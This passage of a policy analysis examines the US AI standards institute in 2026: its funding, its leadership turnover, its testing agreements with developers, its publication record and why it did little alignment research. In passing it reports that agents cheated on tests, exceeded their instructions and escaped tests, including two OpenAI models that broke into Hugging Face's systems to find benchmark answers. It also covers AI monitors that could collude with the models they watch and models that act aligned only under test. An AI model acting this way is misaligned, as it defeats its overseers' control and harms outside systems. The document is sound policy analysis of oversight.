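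The agencies also advise developers to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task. Dreadnode's experiments support this advice, but some models tried to cheat even under explicit rules, so developers need the other controls as well.

Monitoring is more difficult. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies did almost exactly this, because agents produce far more data than people can read. If the monitoring model shares the weaknesses of the model it is watching, or the two cooperate, the company may learn nothing. But people cannot simply replace the AI monitors if there is too much for them to read. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop, Johnson's news outlet, favoured a combination of human oversight,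 technical controls and AI.

The agencies also want senior executives to learn the risks and take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. They want organisations to test their controls before relying on them, with both people and AI systems acting as attackers. They would allow AI attackers only where an agent that went beyond its instructions could not harm critical systems.

Alignment researchers call this kind of work control. Johnson called the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments for AI models. It is also the institute's clearest step into the subject that its misuse guideline had twice excluded. However, it is guidance rather than research, and its ten practices deal with containing, detecting and reporting bad behaviour. None is primarily about training a model to behave better or testing its inclinations before an incident, and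 a developer could follow all ten without learning why its agent had tried to escape.

The practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government, so a company can choose not to report an embarrassing incident.

### Two drafts from November

Two later documents suggest that NIST does not cover the third class consistently. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with particular attention to agents. It groups attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so it covers hostile data and compromised models thoroughly but has no natural place for an uncompromised model that misbehaves. This scope is reasonable for a document on attacks, but a security team that used the draft as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent would miss the type of incident that the October guidance addresses.

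The other draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), comes from the institute itself. NIST released it on 24 November as SP 2400-801 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. An evaluator might measure it by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results.

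Misuse is the obvious application, since the 2025 draft of the institute's misuse guideline recommended measuring how much a model adds to the tools a wrongdoer already has. The new draft may well have other uses, since its title does not limit uplift to harmful tasks and the same experiment could measure how much a model helps a doctor or an engineer. An uplift test measures how well people perform with a model's help, so it would not reveal whether the model had aims of its own.

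## Testing agreements, leadership and publication in 2026

In 2026 the institute had agreements with more American developers than ever, but the only specific models it published evaluations of that year were Chinese. It also lost two directors and changed its name again. According to two former officials, it began reporting informally to the White House.

### From two developers to five

The institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in use a year later. In September 2025 both companies published accounts of the work, which CyberScoop summarised. The companies had given researchers from the American and British institutes access to models, training data and classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers for forbidden content. The researchers studied how well the systems withstood outside attackers and prevented misuse by legitimate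 users.

Access to training data could also have supported alignment research. For example, a researcher who can see which answers a model's training rewarded is more likely to find out why it flatters its users than one who can only talk to it. But the purposes CyberScoop reported were security and preventing misuse.

On 5 May 2026 the number of announced partners rose to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It adds that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. (xAI was not entirely new, since Axios had reported in 2025 that the company had an unannounced agreement dating from the Biden administration.)

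The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, keep testing them afterwards and do other research with the developers. They also support information sharing and encourage voluntary product improvements. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, the taskforce on national security risks that the institute set up in 2024.

Developers frequently supply copies of their models with reduced safeguards or none. These copies suit capability tests but are less useful for judging how the public version behaves, since removing a model's refusals may change its other behavior too. The institute could still use them to study one alignment question, whether a model stays within the limits of its task, as well as to test how much damage it could do. The October guidance on agents that exceed their instructions applies especially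 to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, both of which the institute receives.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may require comparing its answers with classified information, which few private testers can do. But the results are unlikely to become public, and evidence that a model deceived its testers might well stay classified too.

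NIST's announcement doesn't mention alignment or loss of control. It gives the purpose of the research as assessing frontier capabilities and advancing AI security, and Chris Fall, then the institute's director, spoke of understanding frontier AI and "its national security implications". The 2024 agreements had provided for research on "safety risks", a broader term. The new agreements seem to permit alignment research but not require it. "Other research" could include a study of whether models deceive their developers, and NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. The announcement is only a summary, though, and the agreements themselves may go further.

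Microsoft described its aims a little more broadly. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company's parallel agreements with CAISI and UK AISI cover tests of its frontier models, assessments of safeguards, and help with reducing risks to national security and "large-scale public safety". This wording leaves more room for alignment, because an agent that escaped its operators could endanger the public without a foreign enemy being involved.

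By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The public has seen little of this work. The institute's joint reports with Britain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, and since then outsiders have depended heavily on what developers disclose, such as OpenAI's account of the hijacking of ChatGPT Agent. Some of the unpublished evaluations may have tested a model's own tendencies, but the total doesn't show whether any did.

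All this access depends on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain has the same problem. They credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and they write that its early access has been under threat.

The American institute may also have leverage through federal purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum between the institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, on evaluating AI during procurement. NIST, as a standards agency, cannot forbid the sale of an untested model, but the government is a large customer and can decline to buy it. NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data without taking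 possession of it. Developers might allow closer inspection of their models if it relied on similar techniques, and both alignment researchers and security testers would welcome that access.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The joint exercise with Britain that NIST lists for 2026 was an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and updated it on 12 August. It covered only hacking, whereas the 2024 exercises tested American models before release and also covered biology and AI development.

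The test on Chrome's flaws, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Early steps include reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash. The model must then read and write memory that should be off limits, and take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The last step is to run code of the attacker's choice. Because partial progress counts, Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing a single attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

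In the other test, an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had finished six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average than the best American models, which is better evidence of a gap because the average includes progress made in failed attempts.

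The institutes also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability with the statistical method that CAISI had used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They based the estimate on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. The access that CAISI had negotiated with American developers let the institutes run the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, an option the public versions do not offer.

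Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or break into the network. This is a finding about misuse, because the testers had told the model to attack. The institutes specified that it could attack weakly defended systems "when directed to do so".

The exercise was not alignment research, and its published results do not provide indirect evidence about alignment, though the logs might. In the same month, UK AISI published its study of cheating, for which it had searched the records of similar hacking tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Searching the records of Kimi K3's attempts could have shown whether the model went beyond its instructions by attacking systems outside the target, and would not have required Moonshot's permission.

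### Three heads in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI on Monday 20 April 2026 and had lost the job by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes Washington Post reporting, attributes the decision to the White House, where officials were concerned that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company had been fighting bitterly with the administration for months.

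The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, reported that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. This account fits the Post's on timing but differs on who made the decision. The Post's sources were anonymous, though they did give a reason.

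Burns had a background in alignment, and his published research includes a method for detecting, from a model's internal activity, whether the model represents a statement as true. This might one day help to catch a model that gives answers it represents internally as false. Even so, the institute might not have taken up such work under him. Christiano had an even longer record in the field, yet his duties as head of AI safety were mainly to test for dangerous capabilities.

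The reported reason for the dismissal may matter more than the loss of one director. Much of the world's experience in aligning advanced models belongs to people at a few companies, including Anthropic. If having worked there counts against a candidate, the institute will find it harder to hire people who know the subject, even though the AI Action Plan recommended recruiting leading AI researchers into government.

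Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He was in charge when NIST announced the May agreements, but resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of the institute, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

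The department did not publicly explain why Fall left. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported that the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The post was still vacant in early November, 16 weeks after the resignation.

An acting director can keep existing tests going and approve reports, but starting a new line of research is harder, especially if it might produce unwelcome findings about the companies that supply the models. A part-time head who also runs an entire agency has less opportunity to argue for such research.

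### The new name and the White House

CAISI became CAISSI after Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

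The institute probably took its new name in the two weeks after Trump signed the order on 29 September. Reuters was using the name by 12 October, and the institute used it on 16 October in its guidance on incidents. The change is weaker evidence of a new purpose than the June 2025 renaming, which Lutnick accompanied with a list of tasks. The latest name reflects a rule about vocabulary that applies to every federal agency.

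A change in the institute's reporting lines could matter far more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published on 8 November, reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Reuters had reported in October that institute officials were to move to the White House.

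Critics fear that the administration could politicise technical judgments on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such powerful institutions. Others see an advantage in having the office close to the president, because it could gain prominence and perhaps more money, and its warnings might reach people who can act on them.

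The critics are worried about what could happen. The Associated Press did not report that the White House had changed any of the institute's findings, and in May the institute published an inconvenient one, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. But the pressure on its work has grown since then. MeriTalk reported in July that the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies over allegations that they had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The institute's test scores are harder to treat as neutral measurements when the administration receives them while deciding whom to punish.

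Closeness to the White House could help or hinder alignment research. After the summer's escapes, a president's adviser might want to know which American models were likely to break out of a test, and could ask the institute to find out, which would be much faster than waiting for NIST to set up a research programme. The adviser could also keep the answer from the public. An informal arrangement makes this harder to check, because there may be no published order stating what the White House can request or withhold.

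The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. Its statement mentioned the new force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

### Whether the institute stopped publishing

The Associated Press also reported that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". The AP said Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

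NIST's own pages do not fit a complete stop:

| Date in 2026 | Publication or event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 20 July | Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3, updated 12 August |
| August | Congress asks about missing reports |
| Between about 28 August and 16 October | Report on GLM-5.3 |
| 16 October | Joint guidance on incidents |
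| 8 November | Associated Press story |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

The date range for the GLM-5.3 report is based partly on its place in NIST's newest-to-oldest list, between the Kimi K3 assessment and the October guidance. The report's summary also refers to Z.ai's release of the model's weights, which happened two weeks after the model came out on 14 August.

The institute therefore published at least two documents between the questions in August and the Associated Press story in November, possibly one in late August and another in October. The draft on uplift does not contradict the story, because NIST released it 16 days later.

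One possible explanation is that Congress asked its questions between the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. That gap of at least five weeks would not be unusual in itself, since the institute had published no single-model evaluations between its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Another possible explanation is that the complaint was about American models. None of the evaluations on NIST's list for 2026 covers an American model, although the institute had been testing such models under its agreements. This would fit the description of reports on "how safely certain AI systems were performing", but not the word "suddenly", since the last full pre-release report on an American model covered o1 and came out in December 2024. Or Congress may have known of finished reports that the institute was holding back.

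The claim of a complete stop is too strong, but the October and November documents are guidance and contain no new scores for named models. Despite the 40 or more evaluations and the new agreements, the institute had published nothing recent on how the latest American systems behaved in its tests.

Work on methods continued. Earlier in the year NIST had published AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should explicitly state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. This advice is useful for studying rare misbehaviour, because a tester who sees no deception in 100 runs needs a model of how those runs relate to ordinary use before concluding anything about deception in general. AI 800-3 contains no information about how often any particular system deceives people.

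### Rules still taking shape

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported. Companies could follow the framework if officials showed it to them privately, but outside researchers could not judge whether its tests would detect a model with unintended aims, or whether it covered only the weapons and hacking risks that the institute already studied.

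On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

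Those standards could matter a lot for alignment if they require companies to contain and monitor their own agents, as the institute's October guidance recommends. An auditor could then check whether a company had followed the advice. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord remains voluntary.

Three proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, the institute's parent department. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December by the news outlet Transformer, compares them. Each would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

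Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes this power to block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The institute has depended on developers' consent since 2023, and this requirement would end that dependence. It would not guarantee alignment testing, because a regulator could decide solely on whether a model helps people build weapons.

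The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing the problem of unintended aims. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe models before any outside test began. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, giving companies a financial reason to find out what their models do when nobody has told them to cause harm. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

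## Why alignment work stayed small

There are five plausible explanations for why so little of the institute's work so far has concerned alignment: too little money, the habits of a standards agency, political hostility to the word "safety", a division of labour with other testers, and secrecy. Several of them could be true at once.

### Money and staff

The institute is very small for the number of tasks it has. It gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On that count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026.

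Staff numbers are less certain. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, and Transformer wrote two months later that it had more than three times the American institute's staff. These figures suggest an American staff of about 30. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff alone, so both institutes may be somewhat larger. As a rough check, IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

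IFP also estimated what the institute could do with larger budgets. With $26 million a year, it could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it could not join DARPA's work on interpretability, control and robustness. With $84 million, it could spare a small team for that work. If IFP is right, the institute never had the staff for the DARPA work, which is the part of the AI Action Plan closest to alignment research.

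Christiano, the institute's best-known alignment researcher, has since cut his time there to one day a week. He returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in August 2026, according to *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he remains a senior adviser at the institute but will take no part in model evaluations, which were his main duty when he was hired. He left because he thinks the center's research is unusually promising and that other people undervalue it, and his post contains no complaints about the institute. He had been there for more than two years by then, so his departure cannot explain why the institute published so little alignment research while he was head of AI safety.

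Lack of money explains why the institute did little work overall, but not why it chose the work it did. The same small staff completed more than 40 evaluations and a series of reports on Chinese models. The cheating study had two authors and drew mainly on logs the institute already had, so useful work on model behaviour need not be expensive. Pay does not explain the difference from Britain either. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the salary IFP assumes for technical staff in Washington.

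A lack of money only partly explains why alignment work stayed small. The best evidence is the administration's budget request for 2027, which would give the institute $27 million. The $16 million increase is for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. Without new instructions, the institute would probably use more money to do more of what it already does.

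### What a standards agency measures

On 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee on its AI work. The slides list five focus areas for CAISI:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- shape the international environment to support adoption of American AI;
- track the competition between the United States and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
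- protect American AI from adversaries.

None of these is about alignment. The fourth could most easily include it, because a company can hardly deploy an agent securely if the agent ignores the limits of its task. NIST put the cheating study under the heading "Securing AI Agent Systems", alongside the January request for information, which had drawn about 400 submissions. But the slide's summary of the request's questions doesn't mention misaligned objectives.

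The slides also describe four kinds of testing: general capabilities, dangerous capabilities, Chinese models, and agents' resistance to attack. They include no category for how a model tends to behave when nobody is attacking it. They use the word "alignment" only for NIST's conformity with the AI Action Plan and for Chinese models' agreement with the Communist Party.

A standards agency has good reason to start with things it can specify, and alignment has no equivalent of the answer key that a chemistry test can have. Evaluation awareness makes alignment even harder to test. Christiano argues that a model with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every test. A government certificate based on a perfect score might therefore do more harm than no certificate.

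This is a strong argument against certifying models as aligned, but a much weaker one against alignment research. CAISI was willing to score models' political narratives, which meant deciding what counted as a party claim and whether it was misleading. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory told the same committee that it aimed to "transform" how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, and trustworthiness is at least as vague as alignment. It is normally a measurement agency's job to develop better measures of important quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

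Alignment work therefore stayed small more because of the institute's instructions than because alignment is hard to measure. Officials asked the institute to work on other things that are hard to measure, such as foreign influence, but not on unintended aims in AI models. Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable risks" narrowed the instructions further, but the 2024 misuse guideline had already left out accidents.

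### Politics and the word "safety"

If "safety" became an unwelcome word in Washington, the institute's staff may have continued some of the same work by calling it "security" or "measurement". The cheating study, the January request and the October guidance on incidents all fit this idea. NIST still features the cheating study on the institute's page under its newest name, so the institute has not tried to hide it.

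Almost any security project could be counted as alignment work under another name, so this explanation needs a test that some projects would fail. Good evidence would be an experiment with no attacker, a check on whether an agent reports its own actions honestly, or a comparison of how a model behaves when it does and does not think it is being watched. Hiring interpretability researchers to look for concealed aims would also count, but a change of vocabulary alone would not.

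By this standard, the cheating study partly qualifies because it involved no attacker. The hijacking tests do not qualify, and the October guidance is advice rather than research.

The institute's partnerships also offer little alignment work. The March slides name METR as a research partner, but the benefits they list for such partnerships are access to private benchmarks and data, and the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a more typical result. Scale AI produced DualChem, a security benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

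In February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, the British government also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, replacing it with "Security", and stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but the institute's alignment work continued. The trade association techUK (2025) reported in May that the institute's research agenda included alignment and control, and that its control team had recently published work on reducing the risks from misaligned models. A job advert from the institute describes a separate Model Transparency team, which was looking for specialists in fields such as interpretability and alignment evaluations. The institute also studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research elsewhere with grants of up to £1 million (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The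 fund started with about £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

The US institute was not among the founding backers that UK AISI named for its £15 million alignment project, and there is no sign that it has joined since. The CAISI that UK AISI lists as a backer is the Canadian institute. Australia's institute joined in the second round. The US absence is notable because the White House evidently saw some value in this research. It had called for similar funding a week before the launch, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out.

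Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but Britain then expanded its alignment work. The name change therefore cannot have been enough to stop such work in the United States. The more important difference was that the British institute kept alignment in its research agenda, while the American one received a list of tasks that left it out.

A comparison of only two countries is weak evidence, though, and these two differ in other ways. UK AISI had far more money, and its leaders include researchers who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politics may also have affected the American institute through personnel decisions. The White House reportedly removed Burns over his work for Anthropic, while Britain's institute advertises its staff's experience at leading AI companies.

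### Leaving alignment to others

The institute might also do little alignment research because other organizations already do it. UK AISI studies cheating and control, Apollo tests for scheming, METR investigates unintended behaviour, and the developers have their own alignment teams. A staff of about 30 could reasonably decide to work on something else, especially since the institute has a memorandum with UK AISI on sharing research and testing.

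UK AISI seems to have done more than CAISI in both alignment research and security testing, which is evidence against a deliberate division of labour that left security testing to CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not attribute to it, and OpenAI had praised its work on ChatGPT Agent the year before.

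No public agreement assigns alignment to Britain. The closest thing to a formal division of the work is inside the American government, where the AI Action Plan gave DARPA the lead on interpretability and control. That would explain why CAISI did not start its own programme, but CAISI was still supposed to be a partner in that research.

Relying on others also has drawbacks. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. Developers know far more, but CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) argues that competition between them may discourage them from investing enough in slow research on alignment.

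Days before CNAS wrote, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts benchmarks, to find the answers to a hacking exercise. OpenAI appears to have learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. An arrangement that leaves alignment to developers depends on them noticing such behaviour and reporting it.

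Other organisations' work on alignment makes the institute's choice to do little of it less damaging, and may have influenced that choice. But there is little evidence that officials deliberately divided the work among the organisations.

### What silence can tell an outsider

The institute may have unpublished alignment findings. Its agreements provide for sharing results confidentially with developers, and its national security taskforce distributes findings to other agencies.

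There is also evidence of a specific order not to publish. On 26 June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been "directed to cease" publishing its findings on frontier models. Transformer later stated as fact that the administration had stopped publication that month. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If an account by the news site The Information is correct, they were the right people to ask, because Lutnick had invited them in about April to help manage the institute. Reuters relayed that account in October.

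If there was such an order, it did not cover everything, because the institute published assessments of two Chinese models in July. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it. An order given in June 2026 cannot explain the lack of alignment research in the two and a half years before it.

How much the silence reveals depends on how likely the institute would have been to publish. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that it has done a certain kind of study, and let q be the chance that it would have published the study if it had. After seeing nothing, the probability that the study exists is:

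p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an observer starts with p at 50%. If the institute publishes such studies 80% of the time, silence lowers p to about 17%. If it publishes them only 10% of the time, silence lowers p to about 47%.

In 2025 the institute published its work on hijacking, Chinese models and cheating, so it was probably fairly likely to publish any work it did on methods and open-weight models. It published no method for testing deception in that period, which is reasonable evidence that it had no large project on the subject. The chance that it would publish results on unreleased American models was low even then, and has probably been close to zero since June 2026. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of published results on those models, and certainly not that they passed.

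A large research programme is also harder to hide than a single result. It needs staff, partners and a budget, so some trace of it would normally appear in a briefing like the one in March. A classified programme might not appear there, so the slides don't rule one out.

Britain's example again counts against secrecy as the main cause. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, but it still publishes alignment research.

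### The case for a narrow role

There is a reasonable case for the institute to leave alignment research to others even if it gets more money. The government has some advantages over private researchers, such as classified knowledge of weapons and attacks, but no similar advantage in studying why a model flatters its users. Developers can inspect and retrain their own models, and universities and non-profits can study open-weight ones. IFP wants a much larger institute, yet it kept its staffing estimate for tests of backdoors and adversarial robustness low because outsiders can do much of that work, and similar reasoning could apply to alignment.

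The field's immaturity is another reason for caution. Because of NIST's reputation, companies might treat an early NIST test for deception as settled science. They could then train their models to pass it without making them more honest. Christiano adds that detecting misalignment doesn't show how to fix it, though he considers detection important because it could motivate fixes and provide a basis for regulation.

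A narrow role may also protect the institute. It escaped deep cuts in early 2025 partly because industry and Congress valued its technical skills. Judging whether American companies' models are trustworthy would draw more opposition than testing them for chemical weapons risks, and people would have reason to doubt the institute's verdicts because it is now close to the White House.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers an alternative that addresses this last problem. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that the government should not do all the testing itself, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that a company could not pick a friendly one. Fees from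 developers that choose to take part would fund it. But somebody would first have to develop good tests of alignment for the auditors to use.

The case for a narrow role was stronger before the escapes of summer 2026. When a model breaks into an outside company without being told to, its unintended behaviour is a demonstrable security problem. An institute that tests only what models can do when told to attack would miss this risk. It could test for unprompted attacks without doing theoretical alignment research.

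### The case for expansion

Support for a larger institute is broad. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors legislation on the institute, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

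The most ambitious plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo that calls the enlarged body "CAISI+". The proposals differ considerably in what they would do for alignment:

| Proposal | Annual budget | What it offers alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House bill) | $20 million | Writes the institute's current work into law |
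| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | Nothing specific |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Too few staff to work with DARPA |
| IFP, fully equipped version | $84 million | A small team to work with DARPA |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Licensing of bodies that audit models |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | Research on alignment and control; tests for deception and power-seeking |

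CNAS cites funding recommendations of $59 million to $100 million. It argues that misalignment now occurs in the real world, and that incident reports are of little use to a government without the expertise to assess them. It also notes that UK AISI has priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing resources.

However, CNAS does not propose that the institute take over alignment research. It treats that as a separate problem, and asks the government to bring companies together, reassure them that joint work on alignment would not break competition law, and make it easier for them to share information about misaligned models. The institute would evaluate emerging risks. CNAS's case is therefore consistent with the institute doing little alignment research of its own.

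The Federation of American Scientists goes further, proposing an institute with 80 to 150 technical employees and 40–60% of its staff doing technical research, including evaluations, alignment and interpretability. A highly secure computing facility would account for much of the $155–275 million setup cost. The facility matters for alignment because researchers need a model's parameters to study its internal activity, and developers will not hand over their most valuable models if a foreign government could steal them. The memo cites NIST's successful encryption standards as a precedent for industry-wide safety benchmarks. That comparison is somewhat optimistic, since mathematicians can state precisely what a cipher must do, but nobody has managed to state what a model's aims must be with the same precision.

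OpenAI's support is welcome evidence that not all developers regard the institute as a burden, but OpenAI is also one of the companies the institute tests. A well-funded federal tester could make OpenAI's products look more trustworthy, whatever the tests covered. The company has already shown in Britain that it will help pay for alignment research run by a government institute. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work in a similar way. That money could pay for outside alignment grants at little cost to the institute's budget, but a tester that depends on gifts from the companies it tests would need strict rules about who chooses the projects.

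The bill with the $20 million budget may be the easiest to pass, because it mostly confirms what the institute already does. The money would let the institute do the same things slightly better, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer. Legal status would make the institute harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself add alignment to its duties.

The same bill calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some legislators have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. A move could ease that conflict, but those departments would bring their own priorities, and Energy and War already specialise in the weapons risks that take up much of the institute's time.
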